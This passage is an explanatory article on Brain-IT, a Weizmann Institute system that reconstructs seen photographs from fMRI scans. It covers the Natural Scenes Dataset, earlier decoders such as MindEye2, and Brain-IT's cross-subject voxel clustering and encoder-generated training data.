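# Brain-IT: reconstructing seen images from fMRI brain scans

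## What is Brain-IT, and what data does it work with?

Brain-IT is an artificial intelligence system that uses a recording of a person's brain activity to generate a picture of what they were looking at. Michal Irani's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel built it. The recording comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The input is about 40,000 numbers, one for each small cube of brain tissue in the recording, and the output is a colour image.

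In one example from *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025), a volunteer looked at a photograph of two giraffes while lying in a scanner. Brain-IT later received the volunteer's brain response without the photograph. One half of the system recovered the outlines of both animals as a coarse sketch. An image generator then turned the sketch into a finished picture, guided by a second set of clues about what the photograph showed. The generator creates every pixel of this new image, which is meant to resemble the photograph in content and layout. The group reports closer matches than earlier systems achieved on nearly every standard measure.

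The paper's five authors are Roman Beliy and Amit Zalcher, who contributed equally, Jonathan Kogman, Navve Wasserman and Irani. All five work in the institute's Department of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics. They are a computer vision group and did not use a scanner of their own for this work. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 29 October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in April 2026. The institute publicised the work in mid-September 2026, and many press reports about "mind reading" followed.

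### What an fMRI scan measures

fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity, not the electrical firing of neurons. Active neurons need energy, and nearby blood vessels respond by bringing in more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue uses up. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is weakly magnetic without oxygen and almost non-magnetic with it. The oxygen-poor form disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal from the surrounding tissue, so the signal rises slightly when fresh blood pushes it out.

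The blood response that fMRI measures is slow. Oxygen-rich blood arrives about two seconds after the neurons become active, and the signal peaks after four to six seconds, then falls, usually dipping below its starting level before it recovers. The whole response lasts more than ten seconds, whereas signals from the eye reach the brain's visual areas within tens of milliseconds. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* compares the effect to a long-exposure photograph of a busy pavement, in which the faces blur because the people keep moving. The blur does limited harm when someone looks at a still picture for several seconds, but it is a bigger problem for film, where the picture keeps changing.

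The scanner divides the head into a three-dimensional grid of voxels, and fMRI records the activity in each voxel as a single number. In many studies a voxel is four or five millimetres across and holds a few million neurons. The voxels in the data behind Brain-IT are 1.8 millimetres across, less than a tenth of the volume of a four-millimetre voxel, but each one still combines the activity of a great many neurons that may be doing different things.

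Coarse fMRI measurements can reveal something about a picture because of how the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes what the eyes take in, is laid out. Much of it works like a map, in which neighbouring points in the field of view activate neighbouring bits of tissue. Neuroscientists call this retinotopy, and it means that a voxel's position carries information about where in the picture something is. Other areas respond less to position and more to subject matter. Beliy told Live Science, in *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, that some voxels may respond to edges, textures or locations, while others may respond to categories such as faces and bodies. Colour and shape are also processed in partly separate, though connected, regions. The pattern of activity across thousands of voxels therefore carries information about both the layout and the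 content of a photograph, and a program with enough examples can learn to extract it.

It needs those examples from each brain because the same photograph produces different patterns in different people. Needing data from each person is the main practical obstacle in the field, because scanner time is expensive and nobody can lie still for very long.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Brain-IT learned from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection of fMRI recordings that another team had already made. Kendrick Kay, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues at the University of Minnesota published it in *Nature Neuroscience* at the end of 2021. They scanned eight people many times, whereas brain-imaging studies often scan many people briefly. In a university statement carried by Medical Xpress (2021), Naselaris linked the dataset to a growing effort "to deeply sample a small number of individuals".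 That is the right choice for image reconstruction because a decoder has to learn so much about each brain, though eight people are a weak basis for claims about everyone else.

The eight were healthy adults aged 19 to 32, six of them women, with normal or corrected eyesight and no colour blindness. Each came in for 30 to 40 weekly sessions over a year, according to the makers' description on the Registry of Open Data on AWS. The scanner had a field strength of 7 tesla. Hospital machines usually have 1.5 or 3, and the stronger field helps make such small voxels usable. The team also ran separate scans to chart each person's retinotopic map and locate the areas that respond to particular categories. All eight gave written consent, according to *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, a study that reuses the recordings. The licence allows use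 for research and education.

During each session, participants looked at colour photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes that Microsoft assembled for computer vision research. The team cropped the photographs to squares and showed them at a width of 8.4 degrees of visual angle, about the size of a nine-centimetre print seen from 60 centimetres away. Each picture appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, since eye movements would shift the picture across the retinotopic map. For each picture, they reported whether they had seen it at any earlier point in the experiment.

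An "hour" of data, a unit used throughout the literature on Brain-IT, means one scanning session, which yields roughly an hour of recording. *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli*, another study that reuses the scans, describes a run as 75 four-second trials, 63 with a picture and 12 blank, for a total of five minutes. A session had 12 to 14 runs, and the totals given by the dataset's makers work out to 750 picture trials per session. When Beliy and colleagues write of 40 hours, they mean all 40 sessions of one person.

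A four-second trial is shorter than the blood response that it sets off. By the time the signal for one photograph peaks, the next is already on the screen, so the raw recording is a pile of overlapping responses. To separate them, researchers fit what statisticians call a general linear model, as *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* sets out for these data. The model treats the signal *y* in one voxel at time *t* as a sum:

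*y*(*t*) = β₁*h*(*t* − *t*₁) + β₂*h*(*t* − *t*₂) + … + noise

Here *t*₁ is the moment the first picture appeared, *h* is the typical rise and fall of the blood response, and β₁ is the size of that response to the first picture. Software finds the values of β that best fit the recording. A decoder can then use one β per voxel for each viewing instead of the raw signal. In this field, "the scan" for a photograph means this list of estimates.

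The estimates are noisy. In fMRI, the noise is often as large as the signal, so the Minnesota team planned to show each photograph three times. Averaging three responses reduces random noise by a factor of about 1.7.

Each of the eight participants was meant to see 10,000 different photographs, 9,000 that nobody else saw and 1,000 that all eight had in common. Only participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 completed every trial, according to *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, and results for Brain-IT and competing methods are usually averages over these four. Beliy and colleagues count about 73,000 pairs of image and scan in the whole dataset, which equals the number of distinct photographs in the plan (eight times 9,000, plus the 1,000 shared ones). Counting every repetition separately gives a much larger number, since each person contributed between 22,500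 and 30,000 trials.

As in earlier work on the dataset, the Weizmann group kept the shared photographs out of training and used them for testing, so every Brain-IT score is for pictures that were new to the system. The system had already trained on other scans from the same participants, except in the experiments where the group treated one participant as a newcomer. The test pictures also come from the same collection as the training pictures and were shot and cropped in the same way.

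Brain-IT uses about 40,000 voxels per person, mostly from areas of the cortex involved in vision, rather than the whole brain. The full scanning grid has 120 by 120 by 84 voxels, about 1.2 million, but many of those lie outside the brain. The Weizmann group used a selection that other researchers had prepared for a public modelling competition in 2023.

All of Brain-IT's published results come from brain scans recorded before the system existed. The paper doesn't describe the Weizmann team scanning anyone, and the European Union's summary of the grant behind the work, on the research database CORDIS, states that the project needs "only publicly available datasets" and no human subjects. Some reports got this wrong. Jeffay (2026), in *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel*, wrote that the team showed pictures to people inside an MRI scanner.

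### The machine-learning concepts

Brain-IT consists of several neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software compares a network's output with the correct answer for one example after another, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. In a system like this, each example is a photograph paired with the brain's response to it.

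Such pairs can train two kinds of model. In this field, an encoder predicts brain activity from an image, and a decoder predicts an image, or some description of one, from brain activity. Brain-IT is a decoder, but it depends on an encoder that the same group had built earlier. That encoder estimated how the eight participants would have responded to about 120,000 additional COCO photographs that none of them saw in the scanner. Brain-IT trains on these predicted scans alongside the real ones.

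An embedding is a list of numbers that a network has learned to use to represent something, such as a word, a photograph or a voxel. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a human reader, but the distance between embeddings matters because things that behave alike end up with similar lists. Brain-IT has an embedding of 512 numbers for every voxel of every participant, which captures what the voxel responds to. Two voxels in different participants' brains can have nearly the same embedding, although they are in different places.

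For photographs, Brain-IT relies on embeddings from two older networks. One is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Training moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other pictures' captions. As a result, CLIP embeddings reflect what a picture shows, roughly as a caption would describe it, and are less sensitive to details such as the exact shade of the sky. Brain-IT uses a later, openly available version of CLIP. The numbers it takes from this model are the semantic features.

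VGG is older and simpler. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman designed it in 2014 to identify the object in a photograph. It passes the picture through a stack of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer below. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour at particular spots, and later ones to larger, more complicated shapes. Brain-IT uses the activity of five layers at different depths, but not VGG's final classification of the object. These structural features represent where colours and contours are in the picture.

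Getting from voxels to such features is the job of a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. A transformer handles its input as a set of items, each in the form of a vector (a list of numbers), and lets them exchange information through an operation called attention. Every item *i* offers a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. Whatever is looking for information issues a query *q*. The network multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives a score for how well the two match. It then turns the scores into weights *w*ᵢ that sum to one:

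*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

The output is the weighted average of the values, Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and *d* is the length of the key vectors. Items that match the query contribute most to the result, and the rest contribute almost nothing. The queries come from the items themselves in self-attention and from outside in cross-attention, for instance from a slot that represents one corner of the picture and collects whatever information the brain data contain about that corner. In Brain-IT, the items are summaries of groups of voxels, rather than the pieces of words a chatbot uses.

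Brain-IT produces the final picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise added in varying amounts to millions of photographs. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until it has generated a new, realistic image. Without guidance, the scene is arbitrary, so at every step the network also receives a description of what the picture should contain. Most commercial image generators use a line of text for this. Brain-IT uses semantic features computed from the brain scan, and it starts the process from a noisy version of its own coarse sketch. Because a diffusion model is trained on so many photographs, it can produce a convincing image even from poor guidance. Beliy and colleagues blame this ability for the main fault of earlier systems, whose pictures often looked good but did not match what the person had seen.

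## How did earlier systems turn brain scans into pictures?

These systems all have to extract information about a picture from a scan, then produce a whole image from that noisy, incomplete information. Since 2008, researchers have improved the first step by choosing better features to extract from the brain data, and the second by using better models of what photographs usually look like. Much of Brain-IT's design comes from these earlier systems.

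### From identifying a photograph to reconstructing one

In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (2008), Kay, Naselaris and colleagues began with an easier task than reconstruction. They tried to identify which photograph from a known set a person had looked at. Kay and Naselaris were the study's two subjects, and they later published the Natural Scenes Dataset.

The team recorded how three early visual areas responded to 1,750 greyscale photographs and used the responses to build an encoder. It broke each photograph into Gabor wavelets, small striped patches that differ in position, angle and fineness, and estimated how strongly each voxel responded to each kind of patch. Kay and Naselaris then viewed 120 new photographs. For each scan, the program compared the real activity with the encoder's prediction for each of the 120 photographs and chose the one with the highest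 correlation.

It chose correctly 92% of the time for one participant and 72% for the other, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Those results used brain responses averaged over 13 viewings of each photograph. With a single viewing, accuracy fell to 51% and 32%. A simpler encoder, which used only the position and size of the area each voxel responded to, did much worse on large sets of images, so the voxels evidently carried information about fine structure as well as location.

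Identification only works if the right answer is on the list. ATR's *Reading ‘what you see’*, a page from a research institute in Kyoto, presents simple geometric shapes that a team there reconstructed from scans in 2008, but photographs vary far more. Naselaris and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity*, approached them with Bayes' rule:

*p*(image | scan) ∝ *p*(scan | image) × *p*(image)

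The first factor on the right measures how well an encoder's prediction for an image fits the scan. The second, the prior, is how plausible the image is as a photograph. Many meaningless patterns might fit a noisy scan, and the prior rules most of them out. The Gallant Lab at Berkeley used one encoder for structure, fitted to early visual areas, and another for meaning, fitted to areas further forward in the brain. Brain-IT similarly separates structural from semantic features. The lab calls its method the first successful approach to reconstructing natural images and stresses the importance of the prior.

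Film was harder to reconstruct because the blood response is slow. Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues (2011), in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*, again fitted an encoder to each voxel and used a sample of film clips as their prior. Nishimoto explained in *Brain Imaging Reveals the Movies in Our Minds* (2011) that the encoder had two stages, one for the neurons' response and one for the blood flow that follows it. For the final picture, the team averaged the 100 clips that best matched the scan. According to xcorr's blog post *Decoding fMRI activity evoked by natural movies* (2011), the textbook method of weighting clips by probability hadn't worked well because it typically averaged only two or three clips. Averaging 100 different clips inevitably blurs the picture, which can show only what is in those clips.

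In all of this work, researchers had chosen the visual features by hand. Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, used features that a neural network had learned for itself. Their method predicts from the scan how several layers of an image network would respond to the photograph, then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it produces similar responses. To keep the result natural-looking, the group could add a generator network and adjust the generator's input instead of the pixels. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, a later study that extends the method, gives the central calculation as:

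*z*\* = argmin over *z* of Σₗ γₗ ‖Ψₗ(*G*(*z*)) − *u*ₗ‖²

Here *u*ₗ stands for the layer-*l* features predicted from the brain, *G*(*z*) for the picture the generator produces from input *z*, and Ψₗ for that picture's own features. The weight γₗ sets how much each layer counts. *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance* also reuses the method, with features from 19 layers of VGG. Brain-IT produces its coarse sketch by a related procedure.

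### Training on images without scans

Learned features did not solve the shortage of data. The datasets that most groups used before the Natural Scenes Dataset had 1,200 training photographs, far too few to represent the variety of things people see. Irani's group looked for ways to train on material that did not come in pairs. Beliy, Hoogi and colleagues (2019), in *From voxels to pixels and back*, connected an encoder *E* and a decoder *D* in two loops:

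*D*(*E*(image)) ≈ image

*E*(*D*(scan)) ≈ scan

In the first loop, the encoder predicts a scan from a photograph, which nobody needs to have viewed in a scanner, and the decoder has to recover the photograph from that predicted scan. In the second loop, the decoder turns a real scan into a picture without using the photograph the person saw, and the scan that the encoder predicts from this picture has to match the real one.

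The group first trained the encoder on pairs of scans and photographs, then froze its weights. Otherwise the two networks could have satisfied the loops using a shared code unrelated to brain activity. The decoder then trained on batches of 60% real pairs, 20% photographs without scans and 20% scans without photographs, with 50,000 extra photographs available. Both stages together took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

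The scans without photographs were the test scans. The decoder never received the pictures behind them, but it adapted to the same recordings on which the group later tested it. With real pairs alone, two-way identification was 80.1%. Adding the extra photographs raised it to 83.2%, and then adding the test scans raised it to 85.3%. When the group left out the scan it was about to decode, the score dropped to 84.1%. The group describes the improvement from the photographs as moderate and the improvement from the test scans as dramatic. That may be a fair description of how the pictures look, but the photographs raised the score more.

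Three years later the group dropped the second loop. *Self-supervised Natural Image Reconstruction and Large-scale Semantic Classification from Brain Activity* (Gaziv, Beliy and colleagues, 2022) kept the extra photographs and changed the measure of the decoder's errors. The 2019 version had compared pixels and features from two early VGG layers. The 2022 version compared features from early through deep VGG layers, which also penalized the decoder for getting the picture's content wrong. The group found that with this change, training on scans without photographs no longer made much difference.

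Brain-IT still uses the first loop. Since the encoder's weights are frozen, training the decoder to recover a photograph from *E*(image) amounts to training it on a predicted scan paired with a real photograph. Brain-IT's extra training pairs are of this kind, and the predicted scans come from a newer encoder that covers all the participants.

### The diffusion systems of 2023

By 2023, researchers had the Natural Scenes Dataset and freely available diffusion models, which could produce much better detail than earlier generators. Most of these are latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and use a separate network to expand the result into pixels. A brain decoder therefore only has to predict the numbers the model takes as input.

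Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), in *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, describe and extend a simple system they had built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. It used linear regression, in which every predicted number is a weighted sum of voxel activities. One regression predicted the latent of the photograph, which carries its layout, and another predicted the CLIP embedding of its caption. The pictures kept much of the content but were blurred, probably because errors in the predicted embedding disrupted the generator. Results generally improved when the researchers generated an actual caption from the brain data and used that to guide the generator instead. Adding an estimate of depth made the pictures more consistent when the estimate was accurate, but errors in it made them worse.

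Brain-Diffuser, described in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (Ozcelik and VanRullen, 2023), generates pictures in a way closer to Brain-IT's. It first used regression to predict 91,168 latent numbers from the scan, which an image-compression network turned into a blurry picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The system then enlarged this picture and added noise equivalent to 37 of the generator's 50 steps. The generator removed the noise, guided by two sets of CLIP features, one for the image and one for its caption, both predicted from the scan. The researchers trained only the regressions and used ready-made components for everything else.

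*Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced MindEye, which was built by an open volunteer project. MindEye replaced the regressions with a much larger network, whose main part had 940 million weights. Training moved each scan's embedding towards the CLIP embedding of the photograph the participant had seen and away from those of other photographs. This was enough to identify which photograph someone had seen, as Kay had done in 2008. For one participant, MindEye picked the right photograph from 982 test images 93% of the time, even though more than a dozen of the images showed zebras.

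An embedding that is good enough for matching may not be usable by an image generator, because this kind of training aligns the embedding's direction with CLIP's but not its exact values. MindEye therefore includes a diffusion prior, a small diffusion model that converts the brain-based embedding into one the image generator can use. A second network predicts a blurry image as the starting point. The system generates 16 pictures for each scan and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the one computed from the brain.

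### Learning from several people

MindEye still needed a separate model for each person, trained on up to 40 hours of scans. Participants have different numbers of voxels, and voxel 500 in one brain has no particular relation to voxel 500 in another, so researchers cannot simply train one network on everyone's scans.

MindEye2 solves this with one extra layer. Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *MindEye2*, gave each person *p* a matrix *W*ₚ that converts the list of voxel activities *r* into 4,096 numbers:

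*h* = *W*ₚ*r*

MindEye2 uses 13,000 to 18,000 voxels per person, and each of the 4,096 numbers is a weighted sum of all of them. Everything after this layer is the same for everybody. A network turns *h* into 256 CLIP embeddings, one for each patch of the photograph, and a diffusion prior adjusts them. The adjusted embeddings then guide a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL that the team retrained to accept image embeddings instead of text.

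The team trained the personal matrices and the shared network together, on batches with nine scans from each of seven people. Training did not directly require one person's *h* to resemble another's. But the shared network could only work well if similar pictures gave similar values of *h*, so training pushed the matrices in that direction. Older methods of aligning brains required participants to have seen the same photographs, but this one did not. For an eighth person, the team added a new matrix and continued training on that person's scans.

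The researchers chose a linear layer because simple mappings are less likely to fit noise. But the layer still has between 53 and 74 million weights to learn for each person, and a one-hour session provides only 750 trials.

The first pictures from MindEye2 were often distorted, so the system adds a refinement stage. It generates a caption from the predicted embeddings, then passes the picture and caption to the standard Stable Diffusion XL, which redoes the second half of the noise removal. Finally, it blends the result four to one with a blurry image predicted separately from the scan.

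*MindTuner* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this training on seven people but changes how the system adapts to the next one. The paper argues that a linear layer misses part of what makes each person different. It cites earlier experiments in which people marked where a briefly shown target had appeared. Each person made their own consistent errors, which the paper calls a visual fingerprint. MindTuner freezes each weight matrix *W* in the shared network and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices that together have far fewer weights than *W*. For example, if *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, they have about 65,000 weights, compared with 17 million in *W*. Small non-linear adapters also run directly from the voxels to each layer. These corrections could absorb any difference between people, including differences in anatomy or scan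 quality, so their usefulness is only weak evidence for the fingerprint idea.

MindTuner also changes the caption step. MindEye2 generates its caption from the same embeddings as its picture, so if the embeddings misrepresent a dog as a cat, the caption will probably repeat the mistake. MindTuner instead matches the brain data to a category word through a separately trained link between image and text features, and uses that word to correct the picture.

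### The faults that Brain-IT is meant to fix

Beliy and colleagues' first objection is that these systems usually compress the whole scan into one global vector, such as MindEye2's *h*, before predicting anything about the image. A layer that mixes all the voxels discards the map-like arrangement of the visual cortex. MindEye2 then predicts a separate embedding for each patch of the picture, so information about layout can survive the compression, but the network has to learn from scarce data how to separate it out again. Two systems from 2024, NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA, grouped voxels by anatomical position, but Beliy and colleagues say they still predicted a single global representation of the image.

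The other complaint is that objects in these good-looking pictures are in the wrong place or have the wrong colour, and that sometimes the content itself is wrong. Irani's group made the same criticism in 2019 of systems with older generators, including the one from Kyoto. MindEye2's results give this complaint some support, since the refinement stage made the pictures look better but slightly lowered two of the content scores. Brain-IT starts from MindEye2's retrained image generator and uses a similar refinement stage, so it runs the same risk whenever the guidance from the brain is weak.

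## How does Brain-IT combine the brains of different people?

Brain-IT matches individual voxels across people, whereas MindEye2 and MindTuner can only use what whole scans have in common. Irani's group based this on the observation that two single voxels are more likely to behave alike than two whole scans, both within one brain and between brains. If a voxel in one person's brain responds to pictures in much the same way as a voxel in another's, what a network learns about the first also helps with the second.

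Such matches are hard to find by location alone. Software can warp one brain onto a common template so that the main anatomical landmarks line up, but areas with the same function still end up in somewhat different places. Researchers also can't simply look for voxels that reacted alike to the same pictures, because most photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset were shown to only one person.

*Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data* (2024), an earlier paper from Irani's group, describes a way to convert one person's scans into another's when the two people haven't seen the same photographs. The group trained an encoder for each person and used it to predict how that person would have responded to pictures they had never seen. The group could then use these predictions in place of the missing scans to learn the conversion. But each encoder learned from only one person's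 data.

### The Universal Brain Encoder

*The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate encoders with a single network for all participants, the Universal Brain Encoder. It takes a photograph and the index of one voxel, and predicts that voxel's response. Every voxel goes through the same network and differs only in its embedding, a list of 256 numbers that starts out random and changes during training until the predictions fit. Because the same embedding has to work for every photograph, it comes to represent the voxel's role, such as which part of the picture affects it and whether it responds to edges or to faces.

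MindEye2's method of combining people, which puts everyone's data into a common format, would not work well for an encoder. It suits a decoder, whose inputs differ from person to person but whose output is a picture, which has the same format for everyone. An encoder takes a picture and predicts each person's brain activity, so a common format would discard the individual differences it has to predict. The group tested an encoder built that way, and its predictions were much worse.

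The encoder first passes the photograph through DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabeled photographs. DINOv2 divides the photograph into patches, and the encoder takes features of each patch from five depths, ranging from simple visual details to objects. The group adapted DINOv2 to brain data with small corrections of the kind MindTuner uses.

The next step determines which parts of the picture matter for the voxel. For each of the five layers *l*, the encoder computes a weighted average over the patches *p*:

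*s*ₗ = Σₚ *w*ₗₚ*x*ₗₚ

Here *x*ₗₚ stands for the features of a patch. The weights *w*ₗₚ come from the attention formula given earlier. The query is computed from the voxel's embedding, and each key combines a patch's features with its position. An embedding can therefore put nearly all the weight on the upper left corner, or on a face wherever it appears.

Small networks then process the five averages, and the encoder adds up the resulting features *m*ⱼ to get the predicted response:

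*r̂* = Σⱼ (*e*·*k*ⱼ) *m*ⱼ

The vector *e* is the voxel's embedding, and *k*ⱼ is a learned vector for feature *j*, shared by all voxels. The weights *e*·*k*ⱼ can be negative, so a feature can also lower the prediction.

During training, each batch contains 32 photographs with 5,000 randomly chosen voxels for each. The software adjusts the network and the embeddings together to minimise this error:

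loss = 0.1 × (mean squared error) − 0.9 × cos(*r̂*, *r*)

The first term penalises errors in individual voxels, and the second rewards predictions whose pattern across voxels has the same shape as the measured pattern *r*, even if the overall strength is off. Training on all eight participants took about a day on one graphics processor, and the encoder then takes about 50 milliseconds to predict a whole scan.

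As with Brain-IT, the group kept the shared photographs for testing. For every participant, the joint encoder did better than an encoder trained on that person alone. The group reports an improvement of about 7% for participant 1, who had the best results, and about 15% for participant 8, who had the worst. In participant 1's median voxel, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was about 0.52, and it hardly changed when the group made the embeddings four times shorter or longer. The encoder also predicted 98% of voxels better than chance, but with 982 test pictures this requires a correlation of only a little more than 0.05.

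Sharing a network helps more when data are scarce. In one test, Beliy and colleagues trained the encoder on six participants, froze the network and fitted only new embeddings for participant 1. Using 100 of the photographs that participant 1 had viewed, this encoder outperformed one trained from scratch on all 9,000. Training on the Natural Scenes Dataset also improved predictions for older recordings from weaker scanners, including those from Kay and Naselaris's 2008 identification study.

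### Sorting voxels into functional clusters

The published code from Beliy and colleagues trains the encoder first, then uses it to sort voxels into functional clusters and to produce predicted scans. It then trains the decoder.

The clusters are useful only if the embeddings reflect what voxels do. To check this, the researchers sorted the embeddings of participants 1 and 2 into 20 clusters and looked at which photographs activated each cluster most. In four of them, the top photographs showed food, faces, text and outdoor scenes respectively. Each of these four clusters lay in nearby but different places in the two brains. Even after the researchers aligned both brains to a common template, more than half the voxel positions in each cluster differed. The embeddings also split a known scene-processing area into one part that responded to indoor scenes and another that responded to outdoor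 scenes. The researchers picked these four clusters because they were interesting. The two participants also had relatively clean signals, and the researchers expect less meaningful clusters from people with noisier scans.

Those 20 clusters came from k-means, a simple method that assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre. For Brain-IT, the group used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the embeddings as if they came from a number of overlapping clouds:

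*p*(*e*) = Σₖ πₖ 𝒩(*e*; μₖ, *C*ₖ)

Each cloud *k* is a bell-shaped distribution 𝒩 with a centre μₖ, a spread *C*ₖ and a share πₖ of the voxels. Software fits these values to make the actual embeddings as probable as possible. Each voxel then goes into one cluster, normally the one most likely to have produced its embedding.

Brain-IT groups about 316,000 voxels from eight people into 128 clusters, an average of about 300 voxels per cluster in each brain. The number 128 is a design choice, not a count of natural divisions in the visual cortex, and other numbers worked nearly as well.

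To see how voxels from different places can end up in the same cluster, suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first high for voxels that respond to faces and the second high for voxels that respond to edges in the upper left of the picture. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such neat meanings. The face cluster has its centre at (0.9, 0.1) and the edge cluster at (0.1, 0.9). Both clusters are equally large, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction.

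| Voxel | Embedding | Probability of face cluster | Assigned cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's voxel 12,000 | (0.85, 0.15) | 99.8% | Faces |
| Ben's voxel 12,000 | (0.10, 0.80) | 0.2% | Edges |
| Ben's voxel 31,000 | (0.95, 0.10) | 99.9% | Faces |

Brain-IT can group Anna's voxel 12,000 with Ben's voxel 31,000 because both respond strongly to faces, even if Ben's lies a centimetre further forward in the brain. The two people need not have seen the same photographs; Anna may have looked at a baker and Ben at a football team. One network has to predict both voxels' responses, and because both respond to faces, training pushes their embeddings towards similar values. Brain-IT can then process the two voxels in the same cluster, with weights learned from both people's scans.

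The sorting is a simplification, since a voxel that responds to both faces and food goes into only one cluster. But the clusters determine which voxels Brain-IT summarises together, and the decoder has a separate way of representing what each voxel does.

### Training on scans that nobody recorded

Beliy and colleagues used the encoder to predict all eight participants' responses to the 120,000 extra COCO photographs, producing about 960,000 predicted scans. Each pass through the training data includes all the real pairs and each extra photograph once, paired with one randomly chosen participant's predicted scan.

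Each pass therefore contains about 192,000 photographs, counting each viewed photograph once, and 62% of them were never viewed in the scanner. Press coverage has given a slightly higher figure of about 70%. The share understates how much the extra photographs add for any one person. The first stage of training runs for 60 passes with a new random choice each time, so almost every extra photograph is eventually paired with every participant's predicted scan. For each participant, the system trains on up to 129,000 different photographs instead of 9,000.

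Predicted scans can help train the decoder, even though they contain no new brain measurements, because the encoder that predicts them uses DINOv2, which learned from far more photographs than any brain-imaging study could show. A decoder trained only on real scans has to learn what a zebra looks like in brain data from the few zebras that participants saw. DINOv2 already gives the encoder useful features for zebras, so the encoder only has to learn how voxels respond to such features.

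*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Researchers removed a concept from the training data and then tested models on it. The encoder kept most of its ability to represent the missing concept, while the MindEye2 decoder lost most of its ability to recover it. To score the encoder, the researchers decoded its predicted scans with a version of MindEye2 trained on the concept. This shows that the predicted scans contained information about the concept, which a decoder needs in order to learn from them.

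The Weizmann group made a similar check on ordinary test photographs, using the original MindEye trained only on participant 1's real scans. For each picture, they gave it either a real scan or a predicted one. The two kinds of scan produced reconstructions about equally close to the photographs on three of four measures. On the fourth, which compares image structure, predicted scans did slightly worse. The predicted scans evidently keep most of the information that MindEye can use. Adding the predicted scans to Brain-IT's training improved its scores on most measures.

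But a decoder trained on predicted scans also picks up the encoder's errors. The encoder is most accurate in early visual areas and much less accurate in areas that respond to written words. Beliy and colleagues suggest that signals from those word areas are noisier and that DINOv2 may not capture the relevant features well. For a photograph of a street sign, the predicted scan may therefore be wrong in the voxels that would help most in reconstructing the text.

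Other errors come from the encoder's assumptions. It predicts the same response to a photograph every time, regardless of which picture came before it or how the person's responses have drifted over months of scanning. Its predictions also lack the random noise of a real scan. The absence of noise may make the basic relationship between pictures and brain activity easier to learn, but a decoder also needs real scans to learn to cope with noise.

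A good average score does not rule out such errors. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of another encoder, notes that two equally accurate encoders can still differ systematically in which images they predict will activate a brain region. If the Universal Brain Encoder wrongly treats a voxel as responding to faces, Brain-IT may put the voxel in the wrong cluster, and the voxel's predicted activity will be wrong for thousands of photographs. The real scans in the training set can correct some of this, because the decoder also has to work on them.

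### What people share and what is personal

To decode scans, Brain-IT learns a new embedding of 512 numbers for each voxel instead of reusing the encoder's 256-number embeddings, because the best description of a voxel for predicting its activity may not be the best one for recovering a picture from that activity. Beliy and colleagues report that the two sets of embeddings are very different. Brain-IT also learns an embedding for each cluster, which helps determine how it combines the voxels in that cluster.

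| Part of the system | The same for everyone | Different for each person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal Brain Encoder | All network weights | 256 numbers per voxel |
| Functional clusters | The 128 clusters | The cluster to which each voxel belongs |
| Brain Interaction Transformer | All network weights and 512 numbers per cluster | 512 numbers per voxel |
| Image generator | All network weights | Nothing |

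The personal part of the decoder is still large, at roughly 20 million numbers per person for about 40,000 voxels. MindEye2's personal layer has more than twice as many numbers for fewer than half the voxels. Brain-IT learns an eighth as many numbers per voxel as MindEye2, and the shared network limits what those numbers can do.

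## How does Brain-IT turn brain activity into a picture?

Once every voxel has an embedding and a cluster, Brain-IT can decode a scan. The Brain Interaction Transformer (BIT) turns the voxel activities into structural and semantic features. Beliy and colleagues train two copies of BIT with the same design, one for each kind of feature. A separate procedure converts the structural features into a coarse sketch, and a diffusion model turns the sketch into a finished picture, guided by the semantic features.

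### From voxels to Brain Tokens

The scan for the photograph of two giraffes consists of about 40,000 activity values, one per voxel. BIT multiplies the activity *r*ᵢ of voxel *i* by that voxel's embedding *e*ᵢ:

*x*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

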